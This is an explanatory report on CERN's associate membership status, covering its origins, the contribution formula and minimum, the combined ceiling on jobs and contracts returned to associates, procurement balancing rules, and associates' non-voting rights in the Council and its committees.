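# CERN associate membership and the rights of non-member contributors

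## What is CERN, and why did it create associate membership?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that straddles the French-Swiss border. It builds and runs accelerators, machines that drive particle beams to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Twenty-five Member States fund and govern the laboratory. Another eleven countries are Associate Member States, or associates, which pay a reduced contribution. Associates have no vote, but their nationals may apply for fixed-term jobs and their firms may bid for contracts, within limits. Many more countries, including the United States and Japan, contribute under separate agreements.

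More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. CERN spends much of its budget on the accelerators and covers only part of the cost of the experiments, the large detectors that record the collisions. Funding agencies in member and non-member countries pay for the rest. A country can therefore pay its share of an experiment but little or nothing towards the accelerator that supplies the particles. This funding gap largely prompted the idea of associate membership.

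### What the Convention fixes

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, in 1953: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. It entered into force on 29 September 1954. Under Article II, CERN exists for collaboration among European states in research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its own results or otherwise make them generally available. Under Article III, Member States are to help scientific and technical information circulate, but each may withhold any information it holds if it judges that releasing it would harm its security.

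Each Member State sends up to two delegates to the CERN Council, the governing body, and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget needs two thirds of them. Appointing a Director-General or approving a new programme needs two thirds of all Member States, present or not, and admitting a new member needs all of them. Contributions follow national income, so a large economy pays far more than a small one for the same vote. A state whose arrears exceed what it owes for the current and previous years loses its vote, unless two thirds of the members let it keep voting. States that join late also make a special payment towards capital costs that earlier members have already paid.

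The Convention also bars the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government, and it commits Member States not to influence them.

### The kinds of status in 2026

Older descriptions of CERN give smaller numbers because several countries have joined or changed status in the past three years. The table follows CERN's 2026 list, except for the entry on the pre-stage.

| Status | Who holds it | Main terms |
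|---|---|---|
| Member State | 25 countries | Full contribution, one vote in the Council |
| Associate Member State | Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye, Ukraine | Reduced contribution, limited benefits, no vote |
| Pre-stage to Membership (a temporary form of associate status) | Only Cyprus in February 2026, and Cyprus is leaving it | Preparation for full membership, no vote |
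| Observer | Japan, the United States, the European Union, UNESCO | Attendance at open Council sessions, no vote |
| International Cooperation Agreement only | 43 countries and territories, among them Canada, China and South Korea | Scientific and technical work, no place in the governing bodies |

CERN lists 45 cooperation agreements, including those with Japan and the United States, which also have Observer status. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, would otherwise be a fifth Observer, but the Council suspended its status in March 2022.

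States in the pre-stage to full membership are also associate members. CERN normally expects them to become full members within two to five years, whereas a regular associate may remain one indefinitely. Cernipedia's *CERN Associate Member States* listed Cyprus as the only country in the pre-stage in February 2026, and Cyprus had by then been in it for almost ten years.

Cyprus applied for membership in June 2009 and entered the pre-stage to membership in April 2016. A fact-finding team visited in March 2022 and found that the country was meeting its obligations, but that its particle physics community needed to grow and receive more funding before membership would benefit both Cyprus and CERN. In October 2023 the Council decided to let states in the pre-stage move to regular associate membership where circumstances justified it. Cyprus asked to do so in March 2024, according to CERN Council's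 *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025). Its parliament unanimously approved the change in July 2026, according to Νεοφύτου's *Η Βουλή κύρωσε συμφωνίες για νέο καθεστώς της Κύπρου ως Συνδεδεμένου Μέλους* (2026).

An associate can also become a full member. Lithuania, an associate since 2018, now wants to do so, and the Council's president, Costas Fountas, travelled to Vilnius in October 2026 to discuss it with the country's leaders (Lrytas, *Lietuvoje lankosi CERN tarybos pirmininkas*, 2026).

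### How associate status arose

The provisional council that prepared CERN's Convention could not agree on whether countries outside Europe could join, according to CERN Courier (2014), a magazine that covers the laboratory and its field. The delegates settled on a text that left the question open. Article II refers to collaboration among European states, but no article limits membership to them. The Council returned to the question several times in later decades, and each time it read the Convention narrowly and kept membership for European countries.

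The LHC made that reading harder to accept. When the Council approved the machine in December 1994, it encouraged CERN's managers to seek contributions from outside the membership. Japan offered 5 billion yen, then about 68 million Swiss francs, and became an Observer in June 1995. At the same session, the delegates discussed a first plan for an associate status for non-European states.

The argument for associate membership was about fairness. CERN (1995) explained that some 30% of the laboratory's scientific users already came from outside the Member States, as did 45% of the scientists who had signed the technical proposals for ATLAS and CMS, the two major LHC experiments. The argument was that these physicists would use the accelerator for many years, so their governments should help pay for it and in return have a "voice" in policy on the project. Under the plan, an associate could attend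 the Council and speak there, but only about the activities named in its own agreement. Delegates welcomed the idea but urged caution.

Later in 1995 the Committee of Council, where delegates prepared the Council's decisions, chose not to pursue the plan. It considered cooperation agreements with individual countries, such as the United States, Japan and Russia, more appropriate, as CERN (2002) noted in a new proposal. Such agreements could bring in money and equipment for the LHC without anyone having to decide what place a non-European state should have in the organisation.

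In December 2002 the Council created an associate status for non-European states. The terms that CERN (2002) announced look much like today's: an annual contribution lower than a member's, the right to participate in CERN's activities, attendance at Council, eligibility for appointments and the right of firms to bid for contracts. Almost eight years later, the physicist Straumann (2010) noted in *CERN Council* that there were still no associates. One likely reason is that the obvious candidates had already arranged their part in the LHC by other means. India, for example, had signed a protocol with CERN in 1996 under which it contributed to the machine, and it received Observer status at the same session that created associate status. Becoming an associate would have given such a state fairly modest additional rights in return for an annual contribution.

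The Council set up a working group on enlargement in 2008. While the group was at work, Rolf-Dieter Heuer, then Director-General, described three tiers of participation in *CERN's role in the scientific global village*: the members, which paid for most of the facilities; the Observers, which had made significant contributions to projects; and the countries with collaboration agreements, whose scientists could take part in some programmes but which got no other benefits. He thought the model had worked well but doubted that it would continue to, and he asked whether CERN should reconsider what counted as Europe.

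Part of the pressure for associate membership came from growth in CERN's users, from just over 6,000 in 2004 to almost 11,000 a decade later. Non-member countries accounted for more of that growth than members did. But CERN Courier gave more weight to the question of who would build the next big accelerator. Countries outside Europe had supplied about 10% of the LHC accelerator, mostly as equipment, and the magazine thought it inconceivable that a larger successor could be approved under the same membership and funding arrangements. Associate status would also suit emerging countries that could not afford full membership for the foreseeable future.

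Straumann said more bluntly that it was in CERN's interest to have more members to provide resources. His slides date from August 2010, when some Member States were cutting research budgets and the pension capital of CERN and its sister organisation, the European Southern Observatory (ESO), was more than a billion francs short. He does not link enlargement to these problems, but they are unlikely to have weakened the case for it.

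On 17 June 2010, the Council voted unanimously to open full membership to states anywhere in the world and to create the present associate status, which also has no geographic restriction. According to the minutes, CERN Council's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010), the Council must agree by consensus to each new associate, which then concludes an agreement on its rights and obligations, based on a model. The same resolution abolished the unused status of 2002. It also provided for phasing out Observer status for states after giving them time to make other arrangements, but Japan and the United States still have it sixteen years later.

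In 2002, associate status was a substitute for membership, available only to countries that could not join. It later also became a compulsory step for countries that wanted full membership. CERN (2010) called it the "obligatory pre-stage", and Cyprus, Israel, Serbia, Slovenia and Turkey had already applied for membership by then.

According to Straumann, most Member States were to remain European, and that summer nobody had yet worked out how a Council with far more than 20 delegations could make decisions efficiently, or how large an entrance fee new members should pay. A non-voting status eases the first problem somewhat, because CERN can add a contributor without adding a voter.

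CERN Courier's *Council looks forward to new members and new physics* (2011) reports that the Council endorsed two model agreements that December, one for states seeking only associate status and one for those on the way to membership. The magazine expected the first associates within the year. Israel was the first to enter the pre-stage to membership, and Serbia followed in 2012, but Türkiye became the first regular associate only on 6 May 2015. Warakaulle's *Geographical enlargement* (2025) marked the tenth anniversary of that date.

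### A status outside the Convention

Associate status rests on a 2010 resolution of the CERN Council and on a separate agreement between CERN and each country. The Convention makes no provision for associates. Its rules on voting, contributions and admission apply to Member States, and nobody amended it in 2010 to add a second class of member. When the Council admits an associate, it cites the Convention in general terms and then its 2010 resolution, but no article authorising the status.

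Associate membership has been easy to adjust because the Council can change it by its own decision, whereas an amendment to the Convention needs written acceptance from every Member State. The Council revised parts of the enlargement policy in September 2019 and approved the Standard Terms, the model conditions for associate agreements, that December. It also opened the sideways route that Cyprus took in 2023. However, an associate has no treaty article to appeal to, so it has only the rights written into its own agreement.

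### How a country becomes an associate

Applicants have to meet five criteria, which Emmanuel Tsesmelis, then in charge of CERN's relations with associates and non-members, listed in his 2017 presentation *CERN's Enlargement Policy*: a solid basis in particle physics, sufficiently developed industry, a government willing to support basic research, a long-term commitment to the field, and benefit to both CERN and the applicant. He attached no figures to any of them, so the Council has considerable room for judgement. Straumann recorded in 2010 that individual Member States, not the Council as a body, were to judge democracy, the rule of law and human rights in an applicant country. Since admission requires consensus, one government with strong objections could presumably stop an application on those grounds.

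CERN has not rushed to expand. Its March 2016 strategy favoured countries that could bring scientific and technological expertise, and *Unity through global science* (CERN Courier, 2017) says that enlargement was not "an aim in and of itself". By summer 2016, six years of the new policy had produced two new members and three associates. Charlotte Lindberg Warakaulle, who has worked on the laboratory's diplomatic relations, defended the pace that summer. In *Strengthening CERN and particle physics in a changing global environment*, she wrote that the teams visiting applicant countries check that each country's science, scientists and industry are ready to make use of the status. Delays can also have other causes. The Council warmly received Brazil's candidature in December 2010, but Tsesmelis still listed it as pending in March 2017.

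Chile, the newest associate, was admitted more quickly. Its physicists had worked with CERN since a first cooperation agreement in 1991. CERN received Chile's application on 29 August 2023 and the Council appointed a fact-finding task force that October, which reported in September 2024 that Chile met the criteria. On 26 September the Council authorised the Director-General to send Chile the Standard Terms and to complete the draft agreement once the size of Chile's contribution was clear. The draft went to the Chilean science minister on 16 October, and the minister accepted both the draft and the contribution in a letter of 31 January 2025. The CERN Council's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Chile* (2025) admitted Chile on 28 March.

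Chile and CERN signed the associate membership agreement on 16 May 2025, but it would take effect only after Chile had ratified it (CERN, 2025). Chile also had to join, without reservations, the protocol on CERN's privileges and immunities, which covers the organisation's legal protections. Chile had completed both steps by 2 April 2026, when its associate membership began, 31 months after it applied and twelve months after the Council approved its admission.

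CERN (2026) announced that Chile may now send representatives to the Council and to its finance and scientific policy committees. Chilean nationals can apply for limited-duration staff posts and graduate programmes, and Chilean firms can bid for contracts. Chilean institutes were already taking part in ATLAS, CMS and several other experiments, so the country's new contribution mainly buys a place in the institution and access to its jobs and contracts.

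States that build advanced AI together would also have to decide what to offer countries that can contribute money, equipment or skilled people but that the founders do not want, or do not yet want, as voting partners. CERN already has a working answer in associate membership, but it designed that status for a laboratory that does no military work and publishes its results.

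## What does an associate member pay, and how much may come back?

An associate member's yearly payment to CERN can be as little as a tenth of what full membership would cost. CERN limits its spending to roughly the amount of that payment when it hires the country's nationals and awards contracts to the country's firms.

### The contribution formula

An associate member pays a percentage of its theoretical Member State contribution, the amount it would owe as a full member. CERN calculates that amount using the same method it applies to members. Under Article VII of the Convention, members share CERN's costs according to their net national income, averaged over the latest three years for which statistics exist. The Council may cap any member's share, and it may adjust a contribution for special circumstances such as a low income per head.

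A regular associate pays at least 10%. A state in the pre-stage to Membership starts at 25% or more, and its percentage then rises at a rate the Council agrees, as Tsesmelis set out in 2017. There is also a minimum payment. The annual contribution is therefore the larger of two amounts:

contribution = max(p × T, M)

Here T is the theoretical Member State contribution, p is the agreed percentage and M is the minimum. A country with a theoretical contribution of 50 million francs would pay 5 million as a regular associate at the lowest rate. It would pay at least 12.5 million in its first year as an associate in the pre-stage to membership, and 50 million as a Member State.

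The minimum contribution matters most to small economies. According to Cyprus's 2025 agreement, it was 1 million francs in 2019, and since 2020 CERN has adjusted it every year with the index it uses to keep its own budget in line with costs. The indexation was new, but the 1 million figure dates back to at least March 2017, when Tsesmelis was already quoting it.

The minimum contribution is about 1 million francs, so it overrides the 10% rule for any country whose theoretical contribution is below about 10 million. Six of the 25 Member States pay less than that in 2026, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*: Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Serbia, Slovakia and Slovenia. The financial benefit of associate status is limited for a country the size of Estonia, whose full contribution is 2.1 million francs. As an associate, Estonia would still owe more than 1 million, so it would save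 about half its fee and lose its vote.

The percentage is also negotiable. On 26 September 2019 the Council decided that, when agreeing the contribution, CERN and each associate should take into account the number of CERN users at the country's universities and institutes and any national infrastructure that European particle physicists use. Users are scientists who work at CERN's facilities but are employed elsewhere. The decision followed a Council working group's review of the enlargement policy (CERN, 2019).

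The Council gave neither factor a weight, and the wording quoted in Cyprus's agreement does not specify whether each should raise or lower the contribution. A large number of users is presumably a reason to ask for more, because those users rely on accelerators that the members pay for. A national laboratory open to European physicists is presumably a reason to ask for less, because the country is already contributing in kind. A good national laboratory can help a country resist an increase, but it cannot bring the rate below the 10% minimum.

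Cyprus and CERN agreed on exactly 10%, but in practice Cyprus will pay the minimum. In 2026 it owed 1.15 million francs as a state in the pre-stage. If that was at least 25% of its theoretical contribution, the theoretical contribution is at most 4.6 million francs, and 10% of that is less than half the minimum. Leaving the pre-stage will therefore save Cyprus little at first. It will save more later because its percentage no longer has to rise towards the full rate.

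### What associates pay in 2026

The table compares the 2026 contributions with those in the 2025 edition of CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. The last column gives CERN's (2024) count of its users at the end of 2023, by the country of their home institute. Chile became an associate only in April 2026 and is missing from CERN's list. Its figure is an estimate published by Marca Chile (2025), the country's promotion agency.

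| Associate | 2025 contribution (CHF) | 2026 contribution (CHF) | CERN users, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18,348,250 | 18,906,850 | 145 |
| Brazil | 10,232,950 | 10,953,700 | 135 |
| Türkiye | 4,955,250 | 5,441,400 | 129 |
| Pakistan | 2,053,850 | 2,009,400 | 30 |
| Ireland | Not listed | 1,765,400 | Not yet an associate |
| Chile | Not yet an associate | About 1.7 million for a full year | Not yet an associate |
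| Cyprus | 1,119,450 | 1,150,850 | 14 |
| Latvia | 1,066,250 | 1,070,400 | 21 |
| Ukraine | 1,034,000 | 1,021,800 | 27 |
| Croatia | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 37 |
| Lithuania | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 17 |
| Total without Chile | 40,810,000 | 44,319,800 | |

Member States owe 1,232 million francs for 2026, and the associates supply about 3.5% of the combined total. India and Brazil account for two thirds of the associates' share. Chile will pay only about 1.3 million francs in its first year, three quarters of the annual sum, because under the standard formula a new associate pays only from the quarter in which its status begins.

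If India pays exactly 10% of what it would owe as a full member, its full contribution would be about 189 million francs, slightly more than the United Kingdom's 186 million and second only to Germany's 252 million. Even with the discount, India pays more than Romania or the Czech Republic, which both have a vote.

Contributions depend on national income, so they change from year to year. Between 2025 and 2026, Türkiye's rose by 10% and Brazil's by 7%, while Pakistan's fell by 2%.

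Contributions follow use of the laboratory much less closely. India and Türkiye have similar numbers of users, but India pays three and a half times as much. Per user, India contributes about 130,000 francs, Türkiye 42,000 and Croatia 27,000, compared with an average of about 165,000 for Member States. These figures are rough, since the user counts are older than the contributions and one user may spend far more time at CERN than another, but they help to explain why the Council wanted user numbers taken into account. India and Türkiye both became associates before the 2019 decision.

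Croatia and Lithuania each paid exactly 1 million francs in both 2025 and 2026, although the minimum has been rising with CERN's costs since 2020. The reason is almost certainly the date of their agreements. Croatia signed on 28 February 2019, seven months before the Council's decision. Its agreement is reproduced in Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o potvrđivanju Sporazuma između Republike Hrvatske i Europske organizacije* (2019), the government bill that ratified it. Croatia must pay at least 10% of its theoretical contribution and no less than 1 million francs, and the agreement has no indexation clause. Lithuania's agreement is older, since it became an associate in 2018, and its identical payment suggests the same fixed minimum.

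Latvia, an associate since 2021, probably pays the indexed minimum. Its contribution rose by 0.4% between 2025 and 2026, almost exactly the same percentage as the members' total. If Latvia does pay the minimum, Croatia and Lithuania each pay about 70,000 francs a year less than a new associate of the same size would, and the gap will widen as costs rise. Ukraine, another early associate, also pays less than Latvia.

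The difference is small, but it suggests that countries keep the price in their own agreements when the Council later changes its policy.

### Which jobs and contracts are open to associates

Cyprus's agreement follows the Standard Terms and sets out what a new associate can expect. Cyprus may take part in CERN's scientific, training and education programmes, but the provisions that bring money back to the country are those on jobs and contracts.

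Cypriot nationals may apply for fixed-term staff posts and graduate places, or to become associated members of the personnel, a category that includes students. The agreement reserves no posts for them. CERN selects them under its ordinary staff rules, in competition with all other eligible applicants.

Permanent posts are for nationals of Member States. The Lithuanian Particle Physics Consortium, which coordinates the country's work with CERN, lists long-term employment and the removal of limits on staff numbers and on contracts among the benefits of full membership. According to Tsesmelis, nationals of states in the pre-stage to membership may also apply for indefinite contracts, but only in exceptional and well-justified cases. Cyprus is giving up that possibility by becoming a regular associate.

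For a small scientific community, temporary posts at CERN may matter more than permanent ones. The Croatian government (Vlada Republike Hrvatske) emphasised fellowships for young scientists, longer stays for students and summer visits for physics teachers when it presented its agreement to parliament. These people eventually leave CERN, and some take what they have learned home. A permanent post is better for the person who gets it, but that person may not return home.

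Firms may bid for CERN contracts if their goods or services originate in the associate country. Goods originate where the firm makes them or carries out their last major transformation, regardless of who owns the firm. Goods from a foreign company's factory in Cyprus can therefore qualify, but a Cypriot dealer cannot offer imported equipment as Cypriot. The country may also appoint an Industrial Liaison Officer, who passes information between CERN and the firms.

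Firms from associate members bid under the same procurement rules as firms from member states. In the 2017 version of CERN's Financial Rules, "Member State" includes associates unless the text expressly excludes them. CERN raised several procurement thresholds in June 2024. It now requires three bids for purchases of 10,000 francs or more, and a market survey followed by a formal tender for those of 400,000 francs or more. Contracts of 1.5 million francs or more also need Finance Committee approval (CERN, *Annual Procurement Report 2025*).

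### How CERN balances its contracts between countries

CERN favours countries with poor industrial returns, but it does not promise any Member State a fixed share of its contracts. It measures return with a coefficient, which is a country's percentage share of CERN's spending on a type of contract divided by its percentage contribution to the budget, both over the previous four calendar years. If a country provides 2% of the budget and its firms win 1% of the spending, its coefficient is 0.5.

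CERN calculates one coefficient for supplies and another for services that contractors provide on its site continuously over several years. It leaves out utilities such as electricity, purchases made with external money, and goods from countries that are neither members nor associates. For supplies, it also excludes orders below 2,000 francs. A country is "well balanced" for supplies if its coefficient is at least 1.0, and for on-site services if it is at least 0.4. Below those levels it is "poorly balanced" and can benefit from two rules.

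The first is called alignment. When price decides a contract, the lowest acceptable bid normally wins. But if that bid comes from a well-balanced country, a bidder from a poorly balanced country whose price is within 20% of it may win the contract by matching it, as CERN (2023) explained to Belgian firms. Because bids often contain parts from several countries, in 2023 CERN treated a whole supply bid as coming from a poorly balanced country if at least 60% of its value did. For services, the threshold was 40%.

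Under limited tendering, CERN goes further and invites bids only for goods and services from the 12 countries with the lowest returns. According to CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*, which covered July 2024 to February 2025, CERN did not expect to use the method for more than 25% of its tendering procedures or more than 15% of their value. It would normally want at least four potential bidders for a smaller purchase and six for a formal tender.

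CERN limits how much it will pay for better balance. Where it can split a purchase, it runs a limited tender and an open one side by side and compares the best offers. It rejects the more expensive one if the gap exceeds 20% on a contract of up to 500,000 francs, 15% on one of up to 1 million, or 10% on anything larger.

Associates get this help too. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 12 countries as eligible for limited tendering in the year from March 2026, including the three newest associates, Brazil, Chile and Ireland. A newcomer therefore gets some preference while its firms are still learning how to bid. Under the 2024 guidelines, a full member takes priority over an associate only if the two tie for the last place on the list.

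These rules have had modest success. In the same list, only seven of the 25 full members are well balanced for supplies, and neither Germany nor the United Kingdom is among them. At the end of 2025, the coefficients of Norway and Israel were still below 0.4. Full members can also do badly, then, but unlike associate members they face no upper limit on how much their firms may win or how many of their nationals CERN may employ.

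### How the ceiling works

For an associate, the combined value of jobs and contracts should not exceed its contribution for the year. The annex to Cyprus's agreement describes the procedure:

1. CERN adds up its purchases from the country, using the same method as for the industrial return of Member States. It counts what it has paid and what it has committed during the year but still owes.
2. It adds the cost of the country's nationals on its payroll. This covers staff, graduates, students and associates who receive subsistence payments, but only where CERN's own budget pays for them.
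3. It compares the total with the contribution that the country owes for that financial year.
4. If the total approaches, reaches or exceeds the contribution, CERN must take corrective measures. It may stop accepting the country's firms in new price enquiries and tenders, and stop considering its nationals for new posts, until the total is below the contribution again.

A suspension does not affect existing contracts and appointments. Firms and applicants can still compete for tenders and vacancies that CERN has already published.

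For example, a country with a theoretical Member State contribution of 50 million francs would pay 5 million as an associate at the 10% rate. If CERN spent 2 million on posts for the country's nationals that year, its firms could win contracts worth about 3 million. If they already had orders for 2.8 million by September, another order worth 500,000 would bring the total for posts and contracts to 5.3 million, so CERN could exclude them from the tender. If the posts had cost only 1 million, the total would have stayed below the country's contribution even with the new order.

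Jobs and contracts share one limit, so a country's physicists and manufacturers in effect compete with each other. When the science ministry places more young researchers at CERN, less of the limit is left for the firms that the economy ministry is trying to help. The agreement does not let the country reserve part of the limit for either group.

The ceiling also applies year by year, while return coefficients use a four-year period. The annex doesn't provide for carrying any unused amount into the next year, so the ceiling suits a steady flow of small orders better than an occasional large one. A contract big enough to need the Finance Committee's approval, at 1.5 million francs or more, would by itself exceed the annual contribution of Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania or Ukraine if CERN committed the whole sum in one year. Firms in those countries can compete for large contracts, but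 a win could block other firms from the same country from getting contracts for months.

It is less certain how strictly CERN enforces the limit. The total may not "in principle" exceed the contribution, and CERN chooses the corrective measures. CERN's (2024) slides for a meeting on its procurement rules mention the "impossibility of placing any order" in connection with associates that have reached the ceiling, which suggests that orders stop completely. Its published definitions are milder. Under its award criteria for supply contracts, a country that has reached its ceiling counts as well balanced, so the country's firms lose the right to match a lower bid and the country comes off the list for limited tendering. That classification would have little purpose if CERN always shut such firms out, though it may only serve to remove the country from the list of those that need help.

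Croatia, Lithuania and Ukraine reached the limit in 2025. CERN's list for 2026 marks Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan and Ukraine as having reached it, and none of them pays much more than 2 million francs. The list still places Cyprus and Latvia among the poorly balanced countries for supplies, contrary to CERN's definition, perhaps because nobody moved them after they reached the limit.

### What the ceiling does to the bargain

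An associate member's direct financial return is capped at its contribution. Without this ceiling, associate status would be very attractive to countries with large industries. India, for example, pays about a tenth of its full contribution, but this reduction does not limit how many Indian firms could bid for CERN's contracts. Without the ceiling, those firms could in theory win far more than India pays in, at the expense of firms in countries that pay the full rate.

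In purely financial terms, an associate can normally do no better than break even, and there is no lower limit on what it gets back. Under Article II.5 of Cyprus's agreement, CERN makes no commitment "as to whether the ceiling can or will be reached". An associate whose firms lose every tender and whose nationals get no posts still owes its full contribution.

In a briefing on the Croatian agreement, the country's science ministry, MZO, said Croatia could recover its million francs, and possibly more, through CERN's tenders and projects. Recovering more is conceivable because the ceiling on a country's return applies only in principle. The method for industrial return also excludes purchases that CERN makes with outside money, for example on behalf of the experiments, so those orders should not count toward the ceiling. But the agreement gives no reason to expect a surplus, and a finance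 ministry would be wise to budget for the full cost.

The ceiling is less harsh, though, when compared with what members get. CERN bought goods and services worth 633 million francs in 2025, including purchases with external funds. That is half of the 1,268 million that members and associates contributed that year. A member whose firms won a share of that spending equal to its share of contributions would have recovered about 50 centimes in contracts for every franc it paid, and less without the purchases that do not count towards industrial return. Salaries for its nationals would add to that.

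An associate member that reaches its ceiling has received one franc in jobs and contracts for every franc it paid. A few good contracts are enough to reach it, because the contribution is small relative to the country's economy. A full member pays much more and has much more to gain. If its firms are competitive, they can also keep winning contracts after an associate's firms would have had to stop.

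The ceiling does not cover other benefits, such as what a physicist learns at CERN or later sales by a firm that has proved itself on a difficult CERN order. The Croatian government gave parliament several such reasons for joining, including access to superconducting magnet and detector technology. These benefits are probably a better argument than contracts, but they are much harder to measure.

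### Late payment and leaving

CERN's 2017 rules require half of each contribution by 10 February and the other half by 10 June. Any amount still unpaid at the end of the year then accrues interest at a short-term Swiss franc rate.

Under Cyprus's agreement, if the arrears amount to a full year's contribution on the day CERN publishes its Annual Progress Report, the Council may take whatever measures it considers appropriate, including suspending the country's rights to jobs, contracts and attendance. Under Croatia's older agreement, if the previous year's contribution is wholly unpaid on that date, CERN must suspend Croatia's rights until the money arrives. The newer wording lets the Council make allowances for a country in a crisis, but it also lets the Council choose penalties other than suspension.

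A full member has longer to pay, since it keeps its vote until it owes more than two years' contributions. If a full member falls behind, the Convention does not provide for suspending its nationals' access to jobs or its firms' right to bid. The Council can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, but only by a two-thirds majority of all Member States. An associate in material default can lose its status on a date the Council chooses. Either CERN or the associate may take an unresolved dispute about their agreement to international arbitration, including a dispute over whether CERN wrongly suspended the associate's rights.

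An associate member that chooses to leave keeps its status until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, unless both sides agree on an earlier date. A country that gave notice in January 2027 would have to pay in full for both 2027 and 2028. CERN could still hire its nationals and buy from its firms until the end of 2028, but no new commitment could run past that date, so longer posts and contracts would gradually become unavailable. Full members face the same notice period under the Convention.

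### The price of becoming a full member

An associate that becomes a full member also owes the special contribution towards past capital spending that the Convention requires of late joiners. The Council sets the amount by a two-thirds majority of all Member States. CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' contributions, so the laboratory gains no extra funds. In effect, the new member compensates the others for accelerators and buildings that it will now partly own.

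The CERN Council set the present arrangements on 16 December 2010 and cited them in its resolution admitting Slovenia. Associates do not owe a special contribution because they are not parties to the Convention. They can therefore use the same accelerators for as long as their status lasts, paying towards the original cost only through their annual fee. Cyprus's agreement has no clause crediting those fees against a later special contribution.

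If the country with a theoretical contribution of 50 million francs became a full member, its annual payment would eventually rise tenfold. It would also owe the special contribution, and CERN would still not guarantee it any contracts or posts. Few associates with large economies would find it easy to justify this to their finance ministries on the financial return alone. The sums are less daunting for a small country such as Lithuania, which already pays the minimum.

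## What say do associate members have in CERN's decisions?

Associate members may attend many CERN Council meetings, read the papers in advance and speak, but only Member States can vote.

### Rights in the Council and its committees

Under its 2025 agreement, which follows the Standard Terms, Cyprus may send representatives to Council sessions, except closed meetings, and may ask to speak. The Council's President decides who speaks and in what order.

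Under its rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), the Council holds open, restricted and closed meetings. Open meetings are public. Member State delegates, representatives of associates and senior CERN managers attend restricted meetings. Associates may stay for the whole agenda, whereas Observer states attend only for items the Council has agreed. Closed meetings are for Member State delegates, CERN's management and the chairs of three committees, unless the President invites someone else.

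Associate members may speak but may not make proposals. Only a Member State or the President may propose an amendment, and a Member State must second it before the Council votes. Only Member States may move to postpone an item or send it back. An associate that wants to change a sentence in a budget document therefore needs one Member State to propose the change and another to second it. Associates cannot block a consensus either, because CERN defines consensus as general support among the Member States with no objection from any of them.

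The Finance Committee advises the Council on the budget and approves large contracts itself. CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022) allows an associate to send up to two representatives and two advisers, as many as a full member. Cyprus may ask for the floor there too. If the committee formally votes on a recommendation to the Council, it must record any opinion Cyprus expressed and forward it with the recommendation. The Council receives that opinion for information and does not have to respond. A majority of Member States can ask the committee to meet in closed session, without the associates.

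States in the pre-stage to Membership may also take part in this committee's indicative votes, which are non-binding polls. Cyprus will lose that right when it becomes a regular associate.

Cyprus may send an observer to normal and topical meetings of the Scientific Policy Committee. Its agreement mentions asking to speak in the other two bodies, but not in this one. The seat is still useful for learning early what CERN may do next, since the committee advises on scientific priorities and the money and staff they need (Favre, 2017, *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*).

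Associates may also attend open and restricted Council meetings on the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which sets the field's long-term priorities. States in the pre-stage to membership are regular attendees, while other associates are standing invitees.

### What the Council decides, and in which session

The President prepares a separate agenda for each kind of meeting. The last column of the table is based on the Council's practice between 2018 and 2025.

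| Decision | Majority required | Usual session |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Two thirds of Member States voting | Restricted |
| Medium-term plan, covering five years | Simple majority of Member States voting | Restricted |
| Scale of contributions | Two thirds of all Member States | Restricted |
| New programme, such as an accelerator | Two thirds of all Member States | Depends on the agenda |
| Appointment of the Director-General | Two thirds of all Member States | Closed |
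| Admission of a Member State | All Member States | Closed |
| Admission of an associate | Consensus of Member States | Closed |

Associates can therefore be present for most decisions about money. CERN's *Session Program* (2024) lists the medium-term plan, the draft budget for 2025, the contributions of both members and associates, and the procurement rules under the restricted session of June 2024. Representatives of India or Brazil could comment on how much their countries would pay and how their firms would compete for contracts. The final budget for 2026 was also on the restricted agenda in December 2025 (CERN, 2025).

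Associate members are absent when the Council chooses CERN's leaders and sets the terms of associate membership. In a closed session in December 2019, the Council reappointed Fabiola Gianotti as Director-General, approved the revised Standard Terms and chose the team to review Pakistan's associate status (CERN's *Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Session of the Council* (2019)). In another closed session in September 2021, it admitted Brazil and appointed teams to review India, Pakistan and Ukraine (CERN's *Two Hundred and Fourth Session of the Council* (2021)).

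The Council followed the same practice on 28 March 2025, when it admitted Ireland, Chile and Cyprus in closed session. CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of Ireland as an Associate Member State* (2025) records this for Ireland.

The Council normally reviews each associate every five years, and it may end the associate status of a country that no longer meets the criteria. Cyprus could comment on the review team's report before it went to the Council, but it would not hear the delegates discuss it. It would also learn little from the minutes, because the minutes of closed meetings normally record only the conclusions.

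Closing some of these discussions makes sense because delegates can speak more freely about a candidate for Director-General, or about a country's failings, when that person or country is not in the room. The case for excluding existing associates is weaker when the Council revises the Standard Terms, since they know best how those terms work in practice. The immediate harm to them is limited, though, because countries such as Croatia have kept the terms of their older agreements.

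### How payment compares with votes

India pays 18.9 million francs in 2026, more than each of eleven voting Member States, according to CERN's list of contributions. Those eleven are Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia and Slovenia. Brazil pays more than six of them do, and Türkiye more than four. Pakistan pays about 64,000 francs less than Estonia, the Member State with the smallest contribution.

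India also pays more than Bulgaria, Estonia, Serbia and Slovenia combined. Those four countries contribute 14.5 million francs and have four votes.

But full members' votes are not proportional to their contributions either. Germany contributes 252 million francs, about 120 times Estonia's 2.1 million, yet each country has one vote.

If India now pays the minimum rate of 10%, a vote would cost it about 170 million francs more each year, which is nine times its present contribution. It would then have one vote in 26.

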